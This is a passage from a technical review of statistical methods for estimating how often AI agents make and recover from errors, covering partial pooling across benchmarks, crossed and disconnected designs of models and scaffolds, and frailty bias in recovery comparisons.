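When time comes in steps, an analyst can pool a whole row of the transition matrix at once. For a run in error, the row contains the probabilities of recovering, failing and staying in error. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over such rows. It has an average row α and a strength γ, where a larger γ means that cells differ less. If a cell has N steps in the state, of which n(j) lead to outcome j, the posterior mean is

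(γ · α(j) + n(j)) / (γ + N).

If the average row is 0.20 for recovery, 0.05 for failure and 0.75 for staying in error, and γ = 20, then a cell with six steps in error, no recoveries and one failure has estimated probabilities of 0.154, 0.077 and 0.769. The recovery probability is the same as cell 1's posterior mean in the Gamma–Poisson example because the prior again counts as 4 recoveries in 20 steps. The three probabilities always add up to 1, which separate Poisson regressions do not guarantee.

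The method applies a single pooling strength, γ, to the whole row, so the analyst can't pool rare failures heavily and common recoveries lightly. Its basic form has no covariates and treats groups as a flat list, so it can't use the fact that two cells share a scaffold.

*Hierarchical Absorbing Markov Chain Models for Pooling Sparse Combat Sequence Data* (Halverson, Heiner and colleagues, 2026) applies Dirichlet pooling to Brazilian jiu-jitsu. The data are 244 sequences of moves, such as a takedown followed by an attempt to get behind the opponent, from a 2019 championship. Each sequence ends in a submission by one of the athletes or in a reset. The five weight classes had 20 to 81 sequences each, and some transitions were common in one class and absent in another.

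They compared three models. The first pools all weight classes completely. The second gives each class its own rows and pools them through a Dirichlet distribution, estimating α and γ from the data. The third also sorts the classes into clusters, separately for each row. Classes in the same cluster share the same probabilities, and the clusters are partially pooled. The number of clusters is unknown, and the prior makes neighbouring weight classes more likely to share a cluster.

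Halverson and colleagues tested the models on simulated data with five groups and 30 temporary states, repeating each simulation 50 times. In the three scenarios where they compared accuracy, the model that matched how they generated the data did best, and the clustering model was always competitive. Complete pooling gave the narrowest intervals, but when the groups differed, far fewer than 95% of its 95% intervals contained the true value. Coverage stayed close to 95% for the two hierarchical models.

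The clustering model also found the right number of clusters in most scenarios. When there were three true clusters, the average estimate was between 3.00 and 3.01, and when there were five, it was 5.00. When all groups were identical, the average estimate was 1.48, so the model sometimes split groups that did not differ.

These results are encouraging for moderate amounts of data, but the simulations are weaker evidence about very sparse data. Each simulated group had 300 sequences, or 10 for each row the model had to estimate, while the real weight classes had only 2 to 8 per row. In a further simulation with a fixed amount of data per group, increasing the number of groups from 5 to 15 made little or no difference to the error. For agents, this suggests that collecting more recoveries in the cells that matter would help more than adding benchmarks.

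In the real data, getting behind the opponent was the move most likely to lead to a submission in every weight class. The lightest and heaviest classes differed most from the rest. There was a 0.89 probability that takedowns lead to submissions more often in the heaviest class than in the lightest. But Halverson and colleagues found no stark differences in the single-step probabilities, and the clusters were uncertain. For the moves that follow getting behind the opponent, the two lightest classes shared a cluster in only about 38% of the posterior draws. Small differences at each step can add up over a sequence, which is also how modest differences in q and r can produce a large difference in pass rates.

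In their exploratory analysis, individual athletes varied about as much as weight classes did, but there was too little data on each athlete to include this variation in the model. Tasks within a benchmark are like athletes within a weight class, but evaluators can run the same task again, so there is less justification for leaving task variation out of an agent study.

### Problem-solving logs from 14 countries

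*Modeling Transition Dynamics and Network Structure in Cross-National Process Data* (Kim, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026) pools data on people doing two computer tasks that resemble those in agent benchmarks. In one task, 9,117 adults had to count the blues CDs in a spreadsheet and enter the number on a website. In the other, 12,557 had to find an authorisation number in an email and use it to exchange a lamp online. The logs record every action and its time.

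The states in this study are the actions, 52 for the first task and 126 for the second, so most possible transitions never occurred. Kim and colleagues divided each country's respondents by whether they solved the task, which gave 28 groups per task. In each group, between 63.5% and 92.3% of the transitions that occurred happened fewer than five times.

Their model multiplies a baseline rate for each transition by several factors:

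rate = baseline × person's speed × e^(effects of the person's characteristics and of key actions)

Key actions are those most strongly associated with solving the task, such as sorting the spreadsheet by genre. The model uses the same baseline rates for every country, because most transitions are too rare to estimate separately for each of the 14 countries. The other effects vary by country and are partially pooled. The likelihood has the same form as the one for recovery rates.

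In both tasks and all 14 countries, older people moved more slowly between actions and people with more computer experience moved faster. Other effects were less consistent. For example, women and men differed clearly in 11 countries on the CD task but in only three on the lamp task. Slovakia was the slowest country on both tasks, while Finland was fastest on one and South Korea on the other.

Some effects were almost identical across countries after pooling. Among people who solved the CD task, the effect of starting from a key action, when the next action was not key, ranged only from −1.20 to −1.23 on the log scale. The countries may really be alike, but the prior can also produce such close agreement. Kim and colleagues gave the variance between countries an inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.001, which favours spreads close to zero when the data are weak.

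The most useful idea for agents is to share the rates with the least data across benchmarks and let the rest vary. A recovery regression could have one baseline rate for each type of error, such as a wrong file path or a misread web page, shared across all benchmarks. It would then multiply each baseline by factors for the benchmark, model and scaffold. Snorkel AI found that recovery varies widely between types of error, which suggests that these baselines would explain much of the variation in recovery. However, this approach requires error labels that mean the same thing on every benchmark.

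The separation of speed from direction in Kim and colleagues' model also applies to agent errors. In their model, a person's speed multiplies the rates of all exits from an action, so it affects how long the person spends on the action but not what they do next. Likewise, a factor that doubles both an agent's recovery rate r and its failure rate b halves the length of its errors but leaves ρ, the share it recovers from, unchanged. A random effect that enters both rates equally can account for differences in pace between agents, such as those caused by scaffolds that fit more work into a step.

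Dividing people by whether they solved the task is useful for describing how successful and unsuccessful people behave, but the same split is unsuitable for estimating q and r from agent runs because it selects the data by outcome. Estimating q and r separately for successful and failed runs would give both sets of estimates the kind of bias that comes from labelling only failures.

Kim and colleagues also compare the countries' transition networks, in which they assign a probability of zero to any transition a group never made. They warn that a transition missing from a limited sample is not necessarily impossible. Similarly, an agent that has not yet recovered on some benchmark may still be able to do so.

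### When benchmarks are not exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another. This is often false for benchmarks. If failing tests help agents recover, as Rahman and colleagues concluded, an analyst who knows which benchmarks supply such feedback has reason to expect higher recovery rates on them.

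Ignoring known differences between benchmarks biases the estimates for cells with few recoveries. Suppose most benchmarks in a study involve coding, and their recovery rates follow a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 16, so the mean is 0.25 per step. A web benchmark has 2 recoveries in 40 steps, or 0.05 per step. Pooling it with the coding benchmarks more than doubles its estimate, to 0.107.

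Scaffolds have the same problem. Most benchmarks in the data that Hardy and colleagues used pair a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. The specialised scaffolds are not a random sample of all scaffolds, and Hardy and colleagues note that partial pooling does not correct for selective evaluation.

The usual remedy is to add benchmark-level covariates, such as whether the environment runs tests automatically or whether actions can be undone. The benchmarks then only need to be exchangeable after allowing for these features. If the analyst expects web benchmarks to average 0.08 and uses a Gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate 50, the estimate in the example falls to 0.067. But the analyst has to estimate each feature's effect from the same few benchmarks, and nine benchmarks can support at most one or two covariates.

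When nobody knows which features matter, the model can infer clusters from the data, as in the jiu-jitsu study. *Seemingly Unrelated Multi-State processes* (Cremaschi, Argiento and colleagues, 2021) develops a version for people who move between several sets of states at once, and applies it to changes in mental health. People in the same cluster share the same baseline transition rates, the data determine the number of clusters, and the rates can be correlated. If the model clustered benchmarks instead of people, those with good feedback might form one cluster and those without it another. This needs far more benchmarks than most studies have, because a cluster of one or two involves almost no pooling.

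A less demanding change is to replace the normal distribution of benchmark effects with a heavier-tailed one, such as a Student-t distribution. Suppose the average recovery rate is 0.20, the scale of the benchmark effects is 0.3, and one benchmark has 11 recoveries in 250 steps, a rate of 0.044. A normal distribution pulls the estimate up to about 0.083, nearly twice the observed rate. A Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same scale gives about 0.055, because its heavier tails make an unusual benchmark more plausible. The model still pools information across benchmarks near the average.

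There is some evidence that pooling unlike benchmarks helps with agents despite these problems. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimated effect for each AI model with its results on four benchmarks outside the main analysis. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. However, each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and every interval for the difference between the two correlations included zero. The result also concerns success rather than recovery, and a model's general ability may carry over between benchmarks better than its recovery rate does.

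Refitting the model without each benchmark in turn left the estimates mostly stable, but removing CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, weakened the ranking of models more than removing any other benchmark. A pooled result can therefore depend heavily on one benchmark, so the checks on any hierarchical model should include refits of this kind.

The last option is not to pool. This makes little difference where data are plentiful. Pooling moved cell 2's estimate only from 0.150 to 0.152. Not pooling is the right choice when two benchmarks use different definitions of recovery and nobody has relabelled the runs, because an average of two different quantities describes neither benchmark. For a sparse benchmark, however, it leaves a very wide interval. With no recoveries in six steps, the 95% upper limit on the recovery rate is 0.5 per step, and only more runs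 or a defensible assumption about the other benchmarks can lower it.

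## Separating the effects of model, scaffold and task

An analyst can attribute a difference in recovery rates to the model, the scaffold or the task only if some runs differ only in that factor. Whether such runs exist depends on which combinations of the three the evaluators tested, and partial pooling cannot make up for a comparison that is entirely missing.

### Crossed, nested and disconnected designs

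In a crossed design, every model runs in every scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) crossed five models with four scaffolds on three benchmarks. It also tested two vendors' scaffolds, each only with that vendor's own model. The table shows how many of 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each pairing solved, with a dash for pairings that were not run.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Codex | Claude Code |
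|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | – | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – | – |

Codex is nested within GPT-6 Astra because it occurs with no other model. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra does in Codex compared with other scaffolds, but not whether Codex is good in general or suits GPT-6 Astra in particular.

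A design is disconnected when its cells fall into groups that have no model, scaffold or task in common. ReInBench, from Duan and colleagues, has such a design.

| Model | Runs on desktop tasks | Runs on web tasks, in SeeAct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | – |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | – |
| GPT-5 | – | 273 |

GPT-5, the SeeAct scaffold and the web tasks appear only together in the dataset. Agents recovered from a smaller share of errors on the web tasks, but this gap combines the effects of all three. Adding 0.3 to the effect of GPT-5 on the log recovery rate and subtracting 0.3 from the effect of web tasks would leave the regression's predictions for every run unchanged. More runs of this combination would make the estimate of the total gap more precise, but would not reduce the uncertainty about how much each of the three contributes.

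A Bayesian regression will still estimate each effect. Suppose the web agent recovers at exactly half the rate of the desktop agents, and each of the three effects has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 on the log scale. The posterior divides the gap equally among the three effects, so the estimated rate ratio for GPT-5 is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.36 to 1.77. If the analyst doubles the prior standard deviation of the task effect, the estimate for GPT-5 becomes 0.89. The data are the same in both cases and give no reason to prefer either estimate.

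If the effects of model, scaffold and task add up on the log scale, testing two more combinations would separate them. Running GPT-5 on the desktop tasks in one of the other models' scaffolds would show the effect of the model. Running one of the desktop agents on the web tasks would show the effect of the tasks. The rest of the gap would be the effect of the SeeAct scaffold.

Most large collections are incomplete but connected. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, 9 of the 54 models ran on all nine benchmarks, and one general-purpose scaffold ran on eight. The ninth, Online Mind2Web, shares a scaffold only with AssistantBench. Hardy and colleagues show that a connected set of cells is enough to compare any two models when effects are additive. If models 1 and 2 both ran in scaffold A, and models 2 and 3 both ran in scaffold B, adding the two differences gives the difference between models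 1 and 3. But each difference adds its own error, and the result is wrong if model 2 suits one scaffold unusually well.

### Evidence that models and scaffolds interact

Published tests for interaction between model and scaffold seem to concern task success, not transitions between being on track and being in error. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench 4 results, Claude Opus 5 solved five more tasks than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands and 19 fewer in PI. The gap in pass rates differs by 38 percentage points between the two scaffolds, about three standard errors if the runs are independent. However, this is the most striking of many possible comparisons, and Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is less than one standard error. So there is fairly good evidence that the size of the gap depends on the scaffold, but weak evidence that the order of the two models reverses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also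 reports such reversals in task performance within a benchmark.

Kimi K3's success is more consistent. Its best scaffold was openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. Compared with its next-best scaffold on each benchmark, it did better in openJiuwen on 55 tasks and worse on 27, with the rest tied.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the interaction formally in a preregistered experiment. GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models answered 139 questions, up to three times each, in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting, the second has separate planner, actor and rater roles, and the third writes a full plan before carrying it out. A logistic regression used the scaffold, model and difficulty level to predict whether an answer was correct, with a random effect for each question.

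Letting the scaffold's effect on success differ between models improved the fit far more than chance would explain (chi-squared = 83 on 8 degrees of freedom). The regression had no random effects for how particular questions suit particular scaffolds or models, so it may have treated repeated attempts as more independent than they were. Even if the three attempts always had the same outcome, the statistic would be about 28, with a p-value of about 0.0005.

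The size of the effect is less certain. A software defect broke many runs of the Claude models, mainly in the two scaffolds that plan ahead. On the harder questions, the gap in Claude Opus 4.7's success rate between its best and worst scaffolds was 14 points with broken runs counted as failures and 28 points with them excluded. The larger figure could be too high if the defect mostly broke runs on difficult questions. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so comparisons with it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the effect of planning. With broken runs excluded, Opus, the strongest Claude model in the study, had the largest gap on the harder questions, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

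A smaller test on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, shows how easily chance can look like a scaffold effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark. Changing the scaffold moved a model's success score by up to 0.267 and changed the ranking. But they ran each model only once on each of 15 tasks per scaffold, so the largest change, out of 18 possible comparisons, amounts to four tasks. No difference was statistically significant in any of their tests.

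Zhang and colleagues also report that the scaffold explained 2.9% of the variance in scores and the model 0.8%. If neither factor had any effect, chance would still produce, on average, about 1.7% for the scaffold and 1.1% for the model in 180 independent runs. These figures therefore do not establish that scaffolds matter more than models.

In apparent contrast, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted success on coding tasks well without any interaction terms. In their regression, the log-odds of success equal the language model's ability plus the scaffold's ability, minus the task's difficulty. They tested it on model-scaffold pairs absent from the training data, although each model and scaffold had appeared there in other pairs. On SWE-bench Verified, the regression gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure 93.0%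 of the time. The figure was 85.2% for a baseline using only each task's average success rate, and 94.9% for a model fitted to data that included the held-out results.

This test shows that the additive model is useful for prediction, but it is poor at detecting interactions. The baseline shows that most of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, so a pairing of model and scaffold could do several points better or worse than expected with little effect on overall predictive accuracy. When Ge and colleagues replaced the sum of model and scaffold ability with the larger of the two, a very different assumption, accuracy on held-out results fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. They also caution that additivity may fail as developers train models alongside specialised scaffolds.

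The size of an interaction, or how well a scaffold suits a particular model, also depends on which other agents are in the study. *Harness-Bench* (2026) crossed ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and calculated how far each pairing's success score differed from the sum of its model and scaffold averages. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 4.6 points more than expected in the Goose scaffold. Leaving another model, Qwen3.8, out of the calculation reduced this difference to 1.9 points.

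### Better systems and better models

A company choosing an agent to deploy wants to compare combinations of model and scaffold, while a researcher tracking progress in AI may want to compare models across scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Opus 5 in both comparisons on Terminal-Bench 4, but by much more in the second. With each model in its best scaffold, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 57%, a difference of two tasks. On average across the four crossed scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra solved 54% and Claude Opus 5 solved 41%.

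The average gap can describe only these four scaffolds or all the scaffolds that people might use. For these four, GPT-6 Astra's 13-point lead is about three standard errors if all runs are independent. If the four are a sample of all scaffolds, the uncertainty depends on how much the gap varies between scaffolds, and the 95% interval runs from a 38-point lead for GPT-6 Astra to a 12-point lead for Claude.

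Hardy and colleagues measured how useful benchmarks are for answering each question about task success. They analysed 22 benchmarks, nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and 13 from the Harbor Index. For each of the nine Leaderboard benchmarks, they fitted a smaller version of their success model from the previous section, with effects for the task, the model, the scaffold and each pair of these.

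From the variances V of these effects they calculated reliability, the share of the variation relevant to a ranking that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. For a ranking of models tested on T tasks in S scaffolds, it is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/S + V(model × task)/T + V(rest)/(S·T)].

A ranking of complete systems is meant to reflect the scaffold's effect and its fit with the model, so both move into the numerator of the reliability ratio. Across the nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems and 0.15 to 0.84 for models. A leaderboard can therefore rank systems very reliably while providing little information about the underlying models. The system figures are less certain than they look because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds.

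Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by T, the number of tasks. As T grows, the reliability of a model ranking approaches V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold)/S], where S is the number of scaffolds. In these data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On Online Mind2Web, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. A constructed example shows the trade-off, with variances of 1 for models, 0.5 for model × scaffold, 1 for model × task and 3.3 for the rest.

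| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability of the model ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 3 | 150 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.93 |

These figures depend on the models tested as well as on the benchmark. If the models are about equally good, V(model) is small and reliability is low, however well the evaluators designed the tasks.

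### Separate effects on errors and recoveries

The two equations in the previous section give log q and log r their own model, scaffold and task effects. A scaffold that shows the agent the output of failing tests may therefore raise r without changing q, while one that rejects badly formed edits before they change a file would mostly lower q.

Scaffolds can also change the rate b at which errors end in failure. In the study by Li and colleagues, OpenHands stopped 55 runs because the agent kept repeating an identical failing action, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of these runs, Kimi K3 was repeating an edit command that lacked its required content. A rule like this hardly affects a model that rarely makes such mistakes. In PI, whose command line has no default time limit, 34 runs stayed blocked on a final command that never returned, so the agents received no signal to respond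 to. These counts illustrate possible causes but are not transition rates, because they aren't divided by the number of steps that agents spent in error.

An interaction in task success does not imply one in the transition rates. Rearranging the formula for the eventual pass rate P gives the odds of success:

P/(1 − P) = (s/q) · (1 + r/b).

A scaffold that halves q doubles the odds of success for every model. A scaffold that doubles r has a larger effect on models that already recover often. Agents A and B from the first section both pass 80% of the time, but r/b is 1 for A and 4 for B. Doubling r multiplies A's odds by 1.5 and B's by 1.8, which raises their pass rates to 85.7% and 87.8%. A regression on success would show a larger scaffold effect for B, although the scaffold doubles both agents' recovery rates. Interactions in q and r can also cancel out in the pass rate. The studies of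 task success therefore leave open whether models and scaffolds interact in their effects on error and recovery.

Starace's "recovery-from-failure rate" is the share of attempts with at least one tool error that still ended in a correct answer. On the harder questions it averaged 38% in ReAct, 57% in the scaffold with three roles and 51% in the one that plans first. These differences don't settle whether some scaffolds recover better either, because the rate also rises when a scaffold prevents errors. In the constant-rate model, the chance of success after a first error is ρP, because the agent has to recover and then complete the task. Halving agent A's error rate would raise this chance from 40% to 44% without changing how well A recovers.

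### Choosing which cells to run

Seven models and three scaffolds make 21 cells. Nine are enough to connect the design, one fewer than the number of models and scaffolds combined. Those nine are also just enough to estimate the additive effects, so the additive model fits them perfectly and cannot be tested. Each of the other 12 cells provides one check for interaction. A study that cannot run all 21 should still run several more than nine, and should spread the extra cells over different models and scaffolds.

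Which cell to run next depends on the question. To choose between two systems, evaluators need to run only those two cells, on the same tasks. Using the same tasks is important because scaffolds change which tasks agents solve. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that task-specific success varies more between scaffolds than between models.

Adding a scaffold usually improves a comparison of models across scaffolds more than adding tasks does, provided that several models run in the new scaffold. A scaffold run with a single model, like Codex above, doesn't help compare models, because its one result only helps estimate the scaffold's own effect. In the constructed example, going from one scaffold to three brings most of the benefit, and going from five to ten adds only 0.05. Three scaffolds is a reasonable minimum when models and scaffolds interact as strongly as they do in this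 example.

Evaluators who want to make claims about agents' abilities across many kinds of task should also spread their budget over several benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. These savings apply to rankings by task success. Recovery studies will need more runs, because many runs contain no recovery.

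Connections also need to be checked separately for recovery, because a cell provides information about the recovery rate only if its agent made errors there. Suppose a strong model makes no errors on the one benchmark it shares with the other models. That benchmark helps to compare error rates, but for recovery the strong model is disconnected from the rest. Before fitting the regression, analysts should therefore tabulate the exposure and number of events in each cell, separately for each transition. The most useful extra runs for recovery are often on harder tasks that several agents attempt and sometimes get wrong.

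Only repeated runs of the same task with the same model and scaffold can distinguish a lasting fit between the three from chance. When the aim is only to estimate an agent's average, running new tasks is better than repeating old ones. Suppose the variance between tasks is 1 and the variance between runs of the same task is 3.3. With 100 runs, the variance of the estimated average is 0.043 for 100 tasks run once, 0.053 for 50 tasks run twice and 0.073 for 25 tasks run four times. Repetition makes sense when the benchmark has no more tasks, when new tasks are expensive to build or label, or when users care how consistently an agent handles the same job.

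Evaluators who compare scaffolds need to keep everything else the same. *MedicalHarness* (2026) held the tasks, model version, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds fixed. It treated prompts, tool formats and the rules for retrying and stopping as parts of the scaffold, since they come with the scaffold when someone deploys it.

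## Comparing recovery when agents make different errors

Running every agent on the same tasks makes their pass rates comparable, but not their recovery rates. An agent can recover only after it has made an error, and agents make different errors on different tasks. One agent may have a lower recovery rate than another only because its errors were harder to fix.

### Easy and hard errors

Suppose two agents, C and D, attempt the same tasks. Each recovers from 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones.

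| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 20 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 20 |
| Recoveries from easy errors | 64 | 16 |
| Recoveries from hard errors | 4 | 4 |
| Share of all errors recovered | 68% | 50% |
| Errors never recovered | 32 | 20 |

D corrects each kind of error at the same rate as C and leaves fewer errors unfixed. It corrects a smaller share of its errors overall only because it avoids most of the easy errors that C makes and then corrects. A logistic regression with the agent as its only covariate would put D's odds of recovery at 0.47 times C's.

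If better models mainly stop making errors that are easy to fix, models with low error rates will also tend to have low recovery rates, because their remaining errors are harder to fix. The correlated random effects described earlier would then show a trade-off between avoiding errors and fixing them, even if no model had become worse at fixing any given error.

Something like this may have happened in CUA-Recovery, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues that restarts agents from their own errors. According to their paper, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks from a clean start in at least one of three attempts, but recognised 8% to 19% of its errors, depending on how many steps had passed since the error. OpenCUA-72B completed 5.1% of the tasks and recognised 14% to 26% of its errors. Either Kimi-K3 is worse at noticing errors, or the errors that a strong agent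 still makes are harder to notice. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from these figures, because each agent faced different errors.

### Frailty

Selection continues after an error has begun. Suppose an agent has a 0.5 probability per step of fixing an easy error and a 0.05 probability of fixing a hard one, and its errors are split evenly between the two. The pooled recovery rate among unfixed errors is 0.275 in the first step, 0.205 in the second and 0.148 in the third. The rate falls because easy errors tend to be fixed sooner, which leaves a larger share of hard ones, even though no individual error becomes harder to fix.

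Now suppose a new scaffold multiplies the recovery probability of every error by 1.5 at every step.

| Step since the error | Old scaffold | New scaffold | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.413 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.205 | 0.219 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 0.121 | 0.82 |

By the third step, the new scaffold seems to slow recovery. Only 7% of its remaining errors are easy, compared with 22% in the old scaffold. Comparing errors of the same age removes the bias from different step limits, but not the bias from this difference in the mix of easy and hard errors.

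Statisticians call an unrecorded difference of this kind frailty, a term from demography, where frailer people die earlier and leave a hardier population behind. In the simplest frailty model, each error has its own constant recovery rate Zλ, where λ is the average rate and Z is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance v. If Z follows a Gamma distribution, the average recovery rate among errors still open after t steps is

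λ / (1 + vλt).

This is the Gamma–Poisson calculation from the section on pooling, with an error still open after t steps counted as zero recoveries in t steps. If λ is 0.20 and v is 1, the average recovery rate among errors still open falls from 0.20 to 0.067 after ten steps, even though each error's own rate is constant.

The task random effects from the section on pooling are a form of frailty, shared by all the agents that attempt a task. If other agents rarely fix their errors on a task, D's failures to recover there lower its estimated ability less. Allowing each task's effects on errors and on recovery to be correlated also accounts for tasks that both cause errors and make them hard to fix. Task effects adjust only for difficulty that agents share, so they do not help if C and D make different errors on the same task.

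An effect for each error is harder to estimate, because an error in an ordinary log happens once and ends at most once. A falling recovery rate and a mixture of easy and hard errors can therefore fit the data equally well. Economists have the same problem with unemployment, where people may become less employable over time or may have differed from the start. Zhao cites results from the 1980s showing that recorded covariates can separate the two explanations if covariates and frailty multiply the rate. Zhao also cites a 1993 result showing that repeated spells for the same person can separate them under weaker conditions.

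In the arthritis study by Yiu and colleagues, the repetition came from 28 hand joints per patient, which shared random effects at each visit. The regression also included the proportion of past time each joint had been inflamed, so that a joint's history could affect its present rates separately from frailty. An agent regression could include the number of earlier recoveries in the same way, which might help show whether agents in ReInBench learned from those recoveries or were just facing easy types of error again.

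Yiu and colleagues also allowed for some patients having no tendency to develop joint damage, because 69% had none by the end of follow-up. A model of recovery may need a similar group of errors, with a recovery rate of exactly zero. Without it, a regression would treat an agent that makes irreversible errors as merely slow to recover. Dokme and colleagues proved from the environments' code that 15 of their 129 errors had no possible fix. They fixed 57 others and could not determine whether the remaining 57 were fixable.

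### Evidence from repeated runs

Zhao's result about success and task length shows how repetition can separate frailty from a changing rate. The event in that work is failure rather than recovery. A run of a task that takes a human t minutes succeeds with probability

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)ᵏ),

where Z is the task's frailty and s sets the time scale. The risk of failure rises during a task if k is above 1, stays constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Analysts usually see only the average success rate at each task length, which METR describes with the curve

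S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which half of all runs succeed. Zhao proved that every k of at least β can produce exactly this curve, given a suitable distribution of frailty. When β is 0.8, the same curve is therefore compatible with a falling, constant or rising risk.

Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability p². Squaring p doubles the exponent, so a single run of a task 2^(1/k) times as long would have the same success probability. The distance between the one-run and two-run curves therefore gives k. If β is 0.8, both runs succeed at length h 33% of the time when k is 0.8, 36% when k is 1 and 43% when k is 2.

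Reading k as the direction of risk within a task requires several assumptions:

- Runs of the same task are independent, given the task's difficulty. If runs launched together tend to succeed or fail together, the risk will usually seem to rise more than it does.
- Frailty has the same distribution at every task length.
- The choice of which tasks to rerun does not distort that distribution, as it could if evaluators reran long, hard tasks more often.
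- The success curve has the form given above.
- A long task behaves like a short one that simply continues. METR's data cannot test this, because no task appears at two lengths.

If the risk were falling, 1/k would be above 1. Zhao's evidence against a falling risk is strongest in the earlier of two overlapping METR releases, which have 170 and 228 tasks. In that release, the 95% intervals for all five frontier models were entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. For GPT-5, 1/k was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54).

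The newer release gives weaker evidence. Only five of its ten frontier models had enough runs in different batches, and three of those five had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only tasks whose length was measured by timing people, none of the ten models had an interval below 1. Even a clear result could be interpreted in two ways, because k also exceeds 1 if a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

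The same idea works for recovery if evaluators restart an agent several times from each error. In the example with recovery probabilities of 0.5 and 0.05, two restarts from the same error would both recover in the first step 12.6% of the time, compared with 7.6% if every error had a recovery probability of 0.275. Evaluators can also count directly how many steps each recovery took, so they don't need to treat long tasks as extended short ones.

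### Adjusting for the error and the task

If the log records the type of each error, an analyst can compare agents on a common mix of types. On C's mix of 80% easy and 20% hard errors, C and D would both recover from 68% of errors, and on D's mix, both would recover from 50%. The choice of mix can change which agent ranks first when one is better at recovering from easy errors and the other from hard ones. If an agent never makes a certain type of error, its logs contain no evidence about how it would handle that type.

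Which type of error is harder to correct also depends on the help an agent gets, and scaffolds differ in the help they provide, so real error types can't simply be labelled "easy" or "hard". Without help, the models that Dokme and colleagues tested on BFCL corrected 8 of 48 errors involving the wrong item, but only one of 156 involving an unwanted change elsewhere. With guidance on the repair, they corrected 11 of the 48 and 57 of the 156, so the second type became the easier one to correct.

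A more direct measure of an error's severity is how much it lowers the agent's chance of success. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by restarting a coding agent from many points in 47 of its failed runs. The estimated chance of success did not drop at 64 of the 95 steps examined that language models had labelled as the first mistake, and it dropped by 0.2 or more at only four.

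Some of these labels mark steps after the run was already lost, when the chance of success could hardly fall further. The estimates are also rough, because 16 restarts on each side of a step can leave a standard error of up to 0.18. But if many labelled errors don't lower an agent's chance of success, a recovery rate based on them is a poor measure of its ability to undo damage. Measuring the severity of every error would take a lot of compute, since Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 restarts per run.

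Comparing agents only on tasks where both made errors, as in the earlier ReInBench comparison, does not control for differences between those errors. It also excludes tasks that one agent completed without error, so the result applies only to tasks that are difficult for both.

### Starting agents from the same error

Restarting every agent from the same saved error removes differences in the task and the error. Dokme and colleagues chose errors from both successful and failed runs, without checking whether the original agent had recovered. This avoids a bias in CUA-Recovery, which includes only errors the original agent failed to fix.

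In Dokme and colleagues' study, 12 models working without help corrected 28 errors in 1,437 attempts, and GPT-6.1-sol made 16 of those corrections. The desktop agents in ReInBench recovered from 54.8% of their errors. The two studies differ in their models and tasks, and also in the errors they include. Dokme and colleagues selected errors that had changed stored data, while ReInBench also includes visible slips such as clicking the wrong field. A restart benchmark can rank agents on the errors it contains, but it does not estimate ρ, the share of errors they would recover from in ordinary use.

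*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach for phone tasks and added a control by restarting agents both just before and just after an error. On 312 errors located by a language model, GUI-Owl-7B completed 40.4% of tasks when it started before the error and 27.2% when it started after it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate fell only from 62.2% to 58.3%.

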